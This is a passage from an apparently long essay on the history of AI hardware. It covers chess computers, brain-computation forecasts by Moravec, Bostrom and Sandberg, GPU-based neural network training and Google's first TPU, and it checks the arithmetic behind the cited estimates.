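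A GPU would help little here, because Stockfish must evaluate one position before it can choose the next, and sending each position to a separate chip would take longer than evaluating it. The change raised Stockfish's rating by more than 100 points and returned it to the top of the rankings. In 2023 its developers removed the old hand-written evaluation. Stockfish is the strongest program on commodity CPUs, but its developers train the network on GPUs, and much of the training data comes from Leela.

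### How long the leads lasted

The table applies the catch-up formula to leads from these cases, using annual improvement rates of 50%, which was typical of the period, and 8%, Thompson and Spanuth's figure for 2008–2013. The chess rows use Hsu's comparison with a PC program that searched at 7% to 14% of one chess chip's normal speed.

| Comparison | Lead | Years at 50% a year | Years at 8% a year |
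|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3640 and Motorola 68020, equal step time | 2.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Symbolics 3640 and VAX with DEC's Lisp | 3.9 | 3.4 | 18 |
| ANNA and a signal processor, digits per second | about 33 | 9 | 46 |
| One Deep Blue chip and a 1997 PC | 7 to 14 | 5 to 7 | 26 to 35 |
| All of Deep Blue and a 1997 PC | 570 to 1,430 | 16 to 18 | 82 to 94 |

Lisp machines had a modest lead that commodity processors, at the rate they were then improving, could close in two or three years, about as long as a small company needs to design its next model. If commodity processors had improved by only 8% a year, the same lead would have lasted a decade or more. Symbolics might then have had time to cut its prices, although that would not have revived interest in expert systems.

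The chess figures fit the formula less neatly. A standard processor in the 2006 Deep Fritz machine searched about 4 million positions a second, so general chips had passed the single chess chip by then, roughly as the formula predicts. They took much longer to match the whole Deep Blue machine. At 50% a year they should have done so between 2013 and 2015, but in 2017 Stockfish was searching only about 70 million positions a second on 64 threads. Programs do different amounts of work on each position, so the comparison is loose. Still, the PC that beat Kramnik was far slower than Deep Blue, so faster commodity chips alone don't explain its victory.

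A separate calculation from Moravec's figures gives a similar date. *AI's Sudden Boil* shows the computers available to individual AI programs doubling in power every year from 1990, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000. If they had kept doubling every year, they would have reached Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS in late 2011. With growth of 50% a year, they would have reached it around 2020. A desktop computer beat the world chess champion well before either date.

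Chess also shows that specialised hardware can achieve a result first, which the usual lesson drawn from it leaves out. Deep Blue beat a reigning champion nine years before an ordinary PC did. Its design then stopped improving only because IBM stopped funding it. Hsu's proposed successor would have been 12 to 15 times as fast per chip, enough to stay ahead for another six or seven years if ordinary processors got 50% faster each year. A sponsor that wants a result badly enough can keep its lead by paying for each new generation of hardware.

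Such a sponsor also has to know what to build. The rules of chess were fixed, and by the late 1970s programmers had settled on a search method that improved with speed, so Hsu could build it into chips and be confident it would still be the right method when they arrived. The designers of Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation computers were just as skilled, but they built for an approach to AI that the field later largely abandoned. The neural-network engineers picked the approach that eventually won, but about twenty years too early for their companies to benefit.

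## 1997 to 2008: forecasts of the hardware human-level AI would need

After Deep Blue's victory, several researchers tried to work out what hardware human-level AI would need. They had no such program to measure, so they estimated how many operations the brain performs each second, then extended the price trend of computers until an affordable machine could do as many. To do this, each forecaster had to decide which kind of machine to extrapolate and how much someone would pay for it.

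Here "specialised" again refers to a chip's design, and "commodity" to computers that anyone could buy. Forecasters did not always make this distinction in the same way. The best-known pair of dates from this period is for commodity computers and supercomputers, which differed mainly in size and price. Many supercomputers consisted of thousands of fairly ordinary processors, so one can infer little about specialised chips from those dates.

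### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals whether a small patch of the image contains an edge or movement. The retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, a computer needs about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, to match it.

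Moravec's estimate allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he accepted was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that produce the same results as groups of about a thousand neurons. The estimate therefore depends on programmers finding shortcuts for language and planning as good as those they had found for detecting edges in images.

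In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. By that estimate, Deep Blue had a thirtieth of the brain's power, yet it played about as well as Kasparov. The estimate is consistent with that result if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's capacity to chess. Moravec called that fraction plausible but had no measurement of it. A third or a three-hundredth would have been about as easy to believe, and would have implied a brain of roughly 10 million or 1 billion MIPS respectively.

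### Why Moravec expected a cheap universal machine

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed his estimate within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, physicists needed them, and plenty of people were available to do human work. He argued that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

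A personal computer did about 100 MIPS in 1997, so it had to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. That would take until 2027 at the 1980s rate of one doubling every 18 months, or until 2017 at the rate he saw in the late 1990s, one doubling a year.

His low price ceiling also matched the field's experience. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes AI researchers using $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million ones in the 1970s, $100,000 ones in the early 1980s, and personal computers costing a few thousand dollars by the 1990s. Budgets fell as fast as computers improved, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS for three decades.

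Moravec also considered specialised machines. He thought a universal computer might use ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task, but could be reprogrammed when the task changed, as tasks in research usually do. With performance doubling every year, a tenfold disadvantage disappears in 3.3 years, hardly longer than it takes to design a chip. His case for universal machines was strong as long as the price trend held.

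However, some of his evidence involved specialised parts. His list of successes included Sphinx II, a 1992 program that could transcribe continuous speech from strangers. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of specialised signal-processing circuitry.

He also expected developers to train programs on large computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's computer, and copy the results into many cheaper machines. This undermines his argument about supercomputers. Although nobody would use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial worker, a company might well use one to train a program it could copy a million times.

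### Bostrom's range

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as a lower limit and calculated an upper limit by counting signals between neurons. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and put the total at 10^17. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, but the difference moves the forecast date by no more than two years.

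The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, could support predictions beyond about 2012, and the dates for the upper limit rely on it past that point.

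He thought it could take AI researchers up to ten more years to get machines of that capacity, or less if funding agencies realised what was possible. Like Moravec, he assumed that AI researchers would have to wait for hardware that others had paid for. The US government, for example, was buying a $94 million supercomputer to test and develop its nuclear weapons.

Bostrom was more open to unusual designs. He argued that because the brain does so many things at once, many moderately fast processors would be enough, either in one box or on a network. He also discussed much larger chips, which would have to tolerate manufacturing faults because a big chip is likely to contain one. For this he suggested "evolvable hardware", whose circuits reconfigure themselves by trial and selection. In an October 1998 postscript, he welcomed a method of stacking chips. Neural-network hardware had been held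 back by a shortage of connections between chips, and stacking might allow a cube of neural-network modules of any size.

His dates for supercomputers have held up well. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, as he recorded in another postscript, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. Both differed from a cluster of ordinary PCs. IBM built Blue Gene/L from custom chips, whose simple processor cores were of a type used in embedded devices, and Summit did most of its arithmetic on Nvidia GPUs.

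The ten-year lag was, if anything, too long. By 2015 a research group could get 10^14 operations a second from about 16 gaming GPUs at $999 each. Human-level AI did not follow, but Bostrom had treated software as a separate problem. He offered 2012 as a "wild guess" for when neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them.

### The brain emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered copying the brain more literally, by scanning one in fine detail and running a software model of it. The computing power needed depends on how much detail the model must include. Nobody knew this, so for each level of detail they estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power, using either commodity computers or supercomputers. They assumed that performance per dollar improved tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers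 and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

The supercomputer dates appear to contain a mistake. They start from 10^15 operations a second in 2008, which was the speed of Roadrunner, a new machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Roadrunner cost about $100 million, not $1 million. The last column of the table corrects for this with the price formula in the roadmap's appendix, which makes every date seven or eight years later.

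| What the model simulates | Operations a second | Commodity computer | Supercomputer, as published | Supercomputer, corrected to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Spiking network: each neuron's pulses | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Small molecules inside each neuron as well | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

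For the spiking network, the gap between the two kinds of machine shrinks from 23 years to 16. The budget matters just as much, since on the roadmap's figures a project with $1 billion could have the commodity version in 2023, 19 years sooner. The computing requirement is also imprecise. Ten operations for each of 10^15 connections, a thousand times a second, come to 10^19 operations per second, which is ten times the published total. Sandberg and Bostrom call all these figures debatable order-of-magnitude estimates.

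They expected the computer industry to deliver the hardware without help from brain researchers, because the mass market and other supercomputer users would pay for it. But they worried that consumer computing might move in a less useful direction, for instance by trading speed for lower power consumption.

They also noticed that the price of memory was falling faster than the time needed to access it, a problem that doesn't show up in a count of operations. The amount of memory a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access time fell tenfold about every 19 years. As a result, updating a whole brain model would take longer and longer. They suggested that this might favour many small processors with their own memory over a few very powerful ones.

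### Dedicated hardware for emulation

The roadmap describes specialised chips as an alternative that could be more efficient if their circuits closely matched the structure of the brain, but that would be expensive to develop unless the chips had other uses. Sandberg and Bostrom say this expense is why interest in neural-network chips declined after peaking in the early 1990s.

FPGAs avoided part of that expense because researchers could buy standard ones and configure them. In a 2005 experiment, an FPGA simulated a motor neuron about ten times as fast as software did, and four times as fast as the real cell. A more complicated neuron model took no extra time, as long as it fitted on the chip. The roadmap also cites a suggestion by the neuroscientist Henry Markram that FPGAs could speed up whole networks by up to a hundredfold. Commodity hardware would take about 13 years to improve that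 much on trend, so the speedup would bring the spiking network forward from 2042 to 2029. However, the experiment simulated only one neuron. Large, densely connected networks would need new techniques, because signals between neurons have to travel between chips.

The other evidence for dedicated hardware came from climate research. In *Towards Ultra-High Resolution Models of Climate and Weather*, Wehner, Oliker and Shalf (2008) asked what computer could run a model of the atmosphere at a resolution of about a kilometre. They proposed building it from processors like those in consumer devices, adapted to the task. The roadmap reports that this would reduce cost 24- to 34-fold and power about 100-fold. Berkeley Lab, where the three worked, published figures that imply smaller savings, about 13-fold in cost and 50-fold in power: $75 million and under 4 megawatts for about 20 million embedded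 processors, against $1 billion and 200 megawatts for a conventional design.

Even the lower figure would bring an emulation forward by about seven years on the commodity trend. A saving of $925 million on a single machine would more than cover the $725 million that one consultancy estimates it takes to design a large modern chip. But the paper calls its own work a "speculative extrapolation". In 2011, simulations that could resolve cloud systems were still only a hope for the next decade, according to Berkeley Lab's *Supercomputers Take a Cue from Microwave Ovens*.

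In a 2008 presentation, Oliker described the proposed machine's design as using commodity components in new ways, "not full custom design". The designers would save money by fitting standard circuit blocks to one application, so the study supports a compromise between commodity and fully specialised hardware.

A footnote about games is the roadmap's best clue to the hardware of later AI. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate over whether consumer GPUs already offered a billion operations a second for about $0.20. Their trend for commodity hardware gave a price of around $430, some 2,000 times as much. If brain models could run on GPUs at the lower price, the 2042 date would move to about 2021. They called GPUs "special purpose hardware", although they were consumer products, and pointed out that scientists were benefiting from chips that an unrelated market had paid for.

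### What the computing cost in practice

For the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2015) checked these estimates against the computing prices of the time. She converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 floating-point operations a second, which cost around $3 an hour. She wrote that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

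Her price ceiling was about a thousand times Moravec's. A computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker and runs for three years is worth about $1 million, so she thought someone would build human-level AI well before its hardware fell to $1,000, his limit. At her prices, the cost of computing on Moravec's scale fell below $100 an hour in about 2009.

The brain emulations were far more expensive. In 2015, the computing for a spiking network cost about $100,000 an hour, and the two more detailed levels in the table cost about $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. Grace assumed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, which would make the three competitive with a $100-an-hour worker in 2027, 2043 and 2055.

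That assumption soon looked doubtful. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated that computing costs had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. At that pace, the cost of running a spiking network would not fall to $100 an hour until sometime between 2045 and 2063. Grace notes that Moravec had already extended his forecast in 2009, allowing another 20 to 30 years because he thought cost reductions had slowed.

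The 2017 estimate measured how quickly the brain moves information around, rather than how much arithmetic it does, and gave between 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that computers had already matched the brain for the cost of a human worker, a 45% chance that they would do so by 2040, and a 25% chance that they would do so later. The underlying calculation put the date anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future, and the group said it was not confident in the result.

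The slower fall in computing prices also weakens Moravec's argument for universal machines. He granted specialised hardware a tenfold advantage, which would have lasted 3.3 years at the rate he observed but would last 10 to 16 years at the rate reported in 2017. That is long enough for a chip designer to sell several generations of chips.

### How the hardware assumptions turned out

Moravec's date was good, but the hardware that met it, a gaming GPU, was not quite what he had in mind. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699. Its peak rate was just under 3 × 10^13 floating-point operations a second, almost exactly Grace's conversion of his figure. That conversion comes from ordinary computers and may not suit GPUs, so the close match is partly luck. A home computer's CPU with 16 cores running at 5 gigahertz, completing five instructions per cycle on each core, does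 only 400,000 MIPS, or 1/250 of his target.

Other forecasters had given higher figures. In *The Singularity*, an Edge interview from the early 2000s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in about twenty years. At the 2020 price of that GPU, $1,000 bought about a 500th as much. Spending $1 million on the same GPUs would have bought about 4 × 10^16 operations a second, 1/23 of what the roadmap's spiking network required, not counting the cost of connecting them. The first supercomputer publicly shown to do 10^18 operations a second, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached that speed in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

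GPUs were good value in 2008, but their prices then fell more slowly than the roadmap assumed. The price of a billion operations a second fell from $0.20 in 2008 to just over $0.02 in 2020, a rate of about tenfold every 13 years, which is within the range AI Impacts gave in 2017.

The forecasters' assumption about memory was badly wrong. Moravec thought computers would keep about one megabyte for every MIPS, as they had since the 1940s, and Bostrom concluded from the same ratio that forecasters could concentrate on speed. By that rule, a machine that matched the brain would have 100 terabytes of memory. The RTX 3080 had 10 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth as much. This shortage can matter more than speed, as it did for the company that had to buy extra GPUs to hold a language model with 70 billion parameters. Such a model does about 140 billion operations for each token, or piece of a word, that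 it writes. Writing ten tokens a second would use a twentieth of the RTX 3080's arithmetic capacity. But at two bytes per parameter the model fills 140 gigabytes, so holding it would take at least 14 of these GPUs.

The largest error came from estimating the computation needed to run a brain and leaving out the computation needed to train one. An emulation would start with what the original brain had learned, so the roadmap had no need to include training. Language models acquire almost all their abilities in training, and training the large ones of 2023 took on the order of 10^25 operations. A computer with Moravec's 10^14 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years for that. His factory computers, 1,000 times as powerful, would need about three. Companies were willing to pay for such machines because they could sell the trained model to millions of customers, so his idea of training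 once and copying held up much better than his $1,000 limit.

Bostrom also doubted backpropagation, the training method that adjusts a network's connections by working backwards from its errors. He wrote that it was fine for networks of a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He preferred rules closer to those of the brain, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends fire together. Developers of language models have since used backpropagation on networks with hundreds of billions of connections.

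This changed which specialised chips were worth building. The roadmap's dedicated hardware would have followed the brain's layout, with each neuron sending brief pulses to thousands of others at irregular times. Backpropagation relies mostly on matrix arithmetic, which GPUs already did well and which designers can build chips for without knowing any neuroscience.

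## 2005 to 2017: from graphics cards to chips built for neural networks

Researchers began moving neural networks from CPUs to graphics cards in the mid-2000s. In 2012 a team in Toronto used two gaming cards to win the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google was using its own neural-network chip by 2015, and Nvidia added circuits for neural networks to its GPUs in 2017.

"Specialised" again describes a chip's design, and "commodity" describes how easily people can get access to it. A gaming GPU had a narrower design than a CPU but was just as easy to buy. Google's first TPU had an even narrower design, and in 2015 nobody outside the company could buy or rent one.

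### Why graphics cards suited neural networks

A 3D game stores its scenery as triangles. When the player turns, the GPU multiplies the coordinates of every corner by the same small matrix to find its new place on the screen. It then works out a colour for each pixel. On a high-definition screen, this takes about two million short calculations, often sixty times a second, and hardly any of them depend on the result of another.

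Neural networks need much the same arithmetic. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, the parameters that training adjusts, and adds up the products. The weights of a whole layer form a matrix, so computing the layer's output is mostly a matter of multiplying that matrix by the inputs. Developers usually process a batch of examples together, which turns the inputs into a matrix as well and lets thousands of arithmetic units work at once. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), the historian Hansen Hsu writes that neural networks had lacked both affordable access to this arithmetic and large amounts of training data, which the web supplied.

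Early users had to express neural-network computations as graphics operations to run them on a GPU. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) reported that a two-layer network ran more than three times as fast on a GPU as on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. They wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster" because of its cost, obsolescence and poor software, whereas every PC already had a GPU. Buck later led the development of CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007 for writing non-graphics programs for its GPUs. GPUs therefore became more general-purpose shortly before most neural-network researchers began using them.

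### The GPU experiments of 2009 to 2013

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng compared a GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores, with the dual-core 3.16-gigahertz CPU in the same computer. They trained simple two-layer networks to find patterns in patches of photographs, using a highly tuned software library on the CPU to make the comparison fair. The GPU was 12.9 times as fast as the CPU on a network with about 600,000 weights and 72.6 times as fast on one with 45 million, where it processed a million examples in 29 minutes instead of nearly 35 hours.

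The GPU had a larger speed advantage on large matrices because it could work on some calculations while others waited for data. On a design with many small matrices, its speedup fell to about tenfold. For sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, the speedup was 5- to 15-fold.

Copying data to and from the card was slow. The three researchers report that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with arithmetic taking only 0.5% of that time. That share is too low, because even at the card's peak speed the two billion operations would take about 2 milliseconds, or a tenth of the total. Copying still took most of the time by either figure, so they kept all the weights on the card throughout training. This let them train a four-layer network with about 100 million parameters in around a day, while the comparable networks they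 found in earlier papers had fewer than 4 million.

The public breakthrough came in image recognition. In 2011 DanNet, a Swiss network trained on GPUs, won four contests, but on fairly small sets of images. The following year Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network later called AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, in a computer that, according to Hansen Hsu, was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. The team's contest entry, allowed five guesses per photograph, missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry averaged the answers of seven networks, but a single network, with an error rate of 18.2%, would also have won easily.

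The network was too big for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half the neurons on each of two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. The extra capacity reduced the error rate by 1.2 percentage points compared with a smaller version on one card.

Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no CPU training time. Nvidia later measured a 35-fold advantage for a GPU on AlexNet, and although it used newer chips, the same ratio would turn five or six days of training into six or seven months on a CPU. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, which would have been enough for only one or two attempts at CPU speed. The team wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets, and sales of graphics cards for games were going to pay for the faster GPUs anyway.

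Companies with enough CPUs could do without GPUs. In 2012 Google trained a network with more than a billion parameters on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. It learned from unlabelled YouTube images to pick out faces and cats. Google's engineers also trained a modest-sized speech-recognition network on a CPU cluster in less than a tenth of the time it took on one GPU. But few laboratories could afford such a cluster.

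A group at Stanford and Nvidia then repeated the YouTube experiment with commodity off-the-shelf (COTS) parts. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reports training a network of similar size in a couple of days on three servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. With 16 servers and 64 cards, the group trained a network with 11 billion parameters in about three days. The Register (2013), citing *Wired*, put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million and that of the GPU system at around $20,000. The lower figure probably refers to the three-server version, because 64 cards would have cost about $32,000 at their launch price of $499.

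Fast processors also needed a fast network. Copying a gigabyte of parameters between servers over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least 8 seconds, while a GPU needed milliseconds per image to compute how those parameters should change. The group used Infiniband, a much faster type of connection that was common in supercomputers and available off the shelf.

They also changed the neural network to suit the chip, a clear case of the "hardware lottery". Their first program ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped neurons that took input from the same part of the image into blocks, which turned the work into many small, dense matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 890 billion.

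The larger network performed slightly worse. Its best neuron for detecting faces was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the best one in a network of 1.8 billion parameters and 64.7% for guessing. Coates and colleagues had made very large networks affordable, but nobody yet knew how to get better results from them.

### Where a specialised chip's gain comes from

An ordinary processor spends little of its energy on arithmetic. To multiply two numbers, it must also fetch and decode an instruction, find both numbers and store the result. In 2014 Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, published energy estimates for chips made in a 45-nanometre process. A typical instruction used about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers used only 0.2, so a more efficient multiplier could save less than 1%. Reading eight bytes from a large on-chip memory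 used about 100 picojoules, and reading them from a separate memory chip used more than 1,000.

Designers can save far more by making each instruction do more work. Nvidia's GPUs apply one instruction to 32 sets of data at a time. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains how the first TPU goes much further. One 12-byte instruction can multiply a batch of 200 inputs by a 256-by-256 grid of weights, which takes about 13 million multiplications. Control circuits occupy only 2% of the chip. An instruction that does this much work is useful only if the designer knows that programs will need millions of identical multiplications in a row.

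Lower precision saves energy and chip area. Developers mostly train networks with floating-point numbers, which record a value and its scale, much like scientific notation. After training, they can usually round the weights to 8-bit whole numbers, of which there are only 256, and lose little accuracy. Compared with 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 8-bit multiplication can use a sixth of the energy and area, and 8-bit addition can use a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area. Physics simulations generally need more digits, so a chip that also runs them must keep its wider circuits.

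The remaining large overhead is moving data, which a systolic array reduces by passing numbers directly from one multiplier to the next. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described such arrays in the late 1970s and named them after the heart's rhythmic pumping.

### Multiplying two matrices on a systolic array

Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The inputs are two examples, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs for the first are 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22, and the outputs for the second are 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 and 3×6 + 4×8 = 50.

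The array has four cells, and each holds one weight in place. The first number of each example enters the top row from the left, and the second number enters the bottom row one step later. At every step, a cell multiplies the number it has just received by its weight, adds any sum from the cell above, and sends the total down. It also passes the input number to the right.

| Step | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) | Finished results |
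|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | | 19 |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 | 43, 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = 50 | 50 |

The delay in the bottom row makes each unfinished sum arrive at the same time as the number it needs. The array does eight multiplications but reads only eight numbers from memory, four weights and four inputs. A processor that fetched both numbers from memory for every multiplication would read sixteen, and might also have to store and reload the unfinished sums. The saving grows with the size of the array. In the TPU's 256-by-256 grid, each input is read once and used in 256 multiplications.

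The cells here are idle half of the time because there are only two examples. With hundreds of examples, the idle steps at the beginning and end make up a much smaller share of the total.

A chip also wastes capacity when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into pieces the size of its array. One of Google's networks used 600-by-600 matrices, which the TPU processed in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds. A larger 512-by-512 array would have needed only four pieces, but each would have taken four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. Google's engineers calculated that the larger array would have made the chip slightly slower on average.

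### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers began discussing whether to put GPUs, FPGAs or custom chips in their data centres in 2006. They decided against it because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare CPUs at almost no extra cost. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need twice as much computing to recognise the speech with neural networks on CPUs. The company's slides for a 2017 conference talk, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, put the requirement at two to three times the existing fleet. Jouppi traces the concern back to about 2011 in a blog post quoted by AIwire (2017).

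Google's team first tried FPGAs but found them too slow compared with GPUs. It then designed a chip for inference alone, aiming for ten times a GPU's performance at the same cost, while Google bought ordinary GPUs for training. To finish within 15 months, the engineers made the TPU a card that plugged into existing servers and left out features such as circuits for skipping zeros. Developers could keep writing their networks in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, in programs of 100 to 1,500 lines, which avoided most of the rewriting that usually counts against a new chip.

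Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two other chips in Google's data centres, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two GPU chips on an Nvidia K80 card. They used six networks that represented 95% of the company's neural-network inference. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries information from one step to the next. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image. The table gives speeds as multiples of the CPU's.

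| Network | Share of TPU workload | GPU | TPU | TPU relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first | 61% for both | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Fully connected, second | | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| Recurrent, first | 29% for both | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Recurrent, second | | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional, first | 5% for both | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional, second | | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
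| Average weighted by use | | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The TPU's speedup over the GPU varied widely around the average, from 60 times as fast on one network to no faster on another.

Google could not publish what it paid for chips, so the paper uses performance per watt as a stand-in for cost. A complete TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as a CPU server and 14 to 16 times as much as a GPU server, depending on how one averages the results for the six networks. Excluding the host CPUs' power raises these figures to 41 to 83 times and 25 to 29 times, respectively. Google used the higher figures to justify the project, but the lower ones are a better guide to running costs because an owner has to power the hosts too. Both sets of figures assume busy servers. In Google's test on one network, the TPU still drew 88% of its full power at a tenth of full load, while the GPU drew 66%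 and the CPU 56%.

Slow memory limited the TPU's speed. To keep all its multipliers busy, a program had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of weights it read. A fully connected network uses each one-byte weight once per example in a batch, so with a batch of 200 the chip could reach at most about 15% of its peak speed. It reached 13% on the most heavily used type of network. Google's engineers estimated that GDDR5, the memory used in graphics cards, would have made the TPU roughly three times as fast for about 10 extra watts per chip. Raising the clock speed as well would have added almost nothing. A standard part from the games market would therefore have helped more than making the arithmetic circuits more specialised.

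### How fair the comparison was

The K80 was easy to beat because Nvidia had launched it in late 2014 with a design from 2012. Google left out a newer Nvidia family, Maxwell, because those chips lacked error protection for their internal memory, which Google required in its servers. By the time the paper appeared in 2017, Nvidia was selling the P40, which could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's peak of 92 trillion. The K80 chip could do 2.8 trillion floating-point operations a second. Jouppi and colleagues answered that the P40 was not available in early 2015, that nobody knew how much of its peak it could reach within Google's time limits, and that they could also have improved the TPU by giving it better memory.

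Nvidia claimed within days that, with delays under 10 milliseconds, its P40 could do twice as many inferences per second as a TPU. If that is right, the TPU still did about 1.7 times as many inferences per watt of rated power, since the P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75. The P40 was also made with a newer manufacturing process.

A 13-fold lead should last more than six years under the catch-up formula if general chips improve by 50% a year, but Nvidia claimed to have overtaken the TPU in less than two. This was partly due to the K80's age and partly due to specialisation, as the P40 was four times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers as with 32-bit floating-point ones. The formula assumes that the general chip does not specialise, but Nvidia was adopting 8-bit arithmetic, one of the TPU's main advantages.

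Google's time limit also widened the TPU's lead over the GPU. On the most heavily used network, Google's developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. The GPU could meet that limit only with small batches, at 13,461 inferences a second, while the TPU managed 225,000, or 16.7 times as many. With larger batches, the GPU reached 36,465 in 8.3 milliseconds and the TPU 280,000 in 10, so a 10-millisecond limit would have cut the TPU's lead to 7.7 times. A company without such a strict limit, such as one that processed images overnight, would have gained less from a TPU.

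The CPU could have done better too. Its results in the comparison all used floating-point arithmetic, but one network ran about 3.5 times as fast when the engineers rewrote it to use 8-bit numbers. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's lead in performance per watt, excluding the hosts, would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. That is still a large lead, and it applied to work Google was already doing on a huge scale.

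Microsoft chose FPGAs for its data centres in the same period. Its first FPGA system ran convolutional networks 2.3 times as fast as a 16-core server, while the TPU was 40 to 70 times as fast as a somewhat better CPU. Google's engineers admit that this comparison is loose. Microsoft's programmers had to describe circuits in a hardware language for the best speed, but they could reuse the same chips for search or data compression.

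### AlphaGo's change of hardware

One of the six networks in Google's tests came from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program for the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional player without a handicap. That version ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016 used 48 TPUs.

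DeepMind had also improved the program between the two matches, so nobody can say how much the TPUs contributed. The next version suggests the software mattered more. AlphaGo Master used only four TPUs in one machine, yet DeepMind rated it about 1,100 points higher than the program that beat Lee. It also won all 60 online games it played against leading professionals around the start of 2017.

TPUs did not replace GPUs entirely. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, also played on four TPUs in 2017, but DeepMind used 64 GPUs to train its network. The first TPU could not train the network because it lacked the floating-point arithmetic that training needed.

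### Nvidia's matrix units

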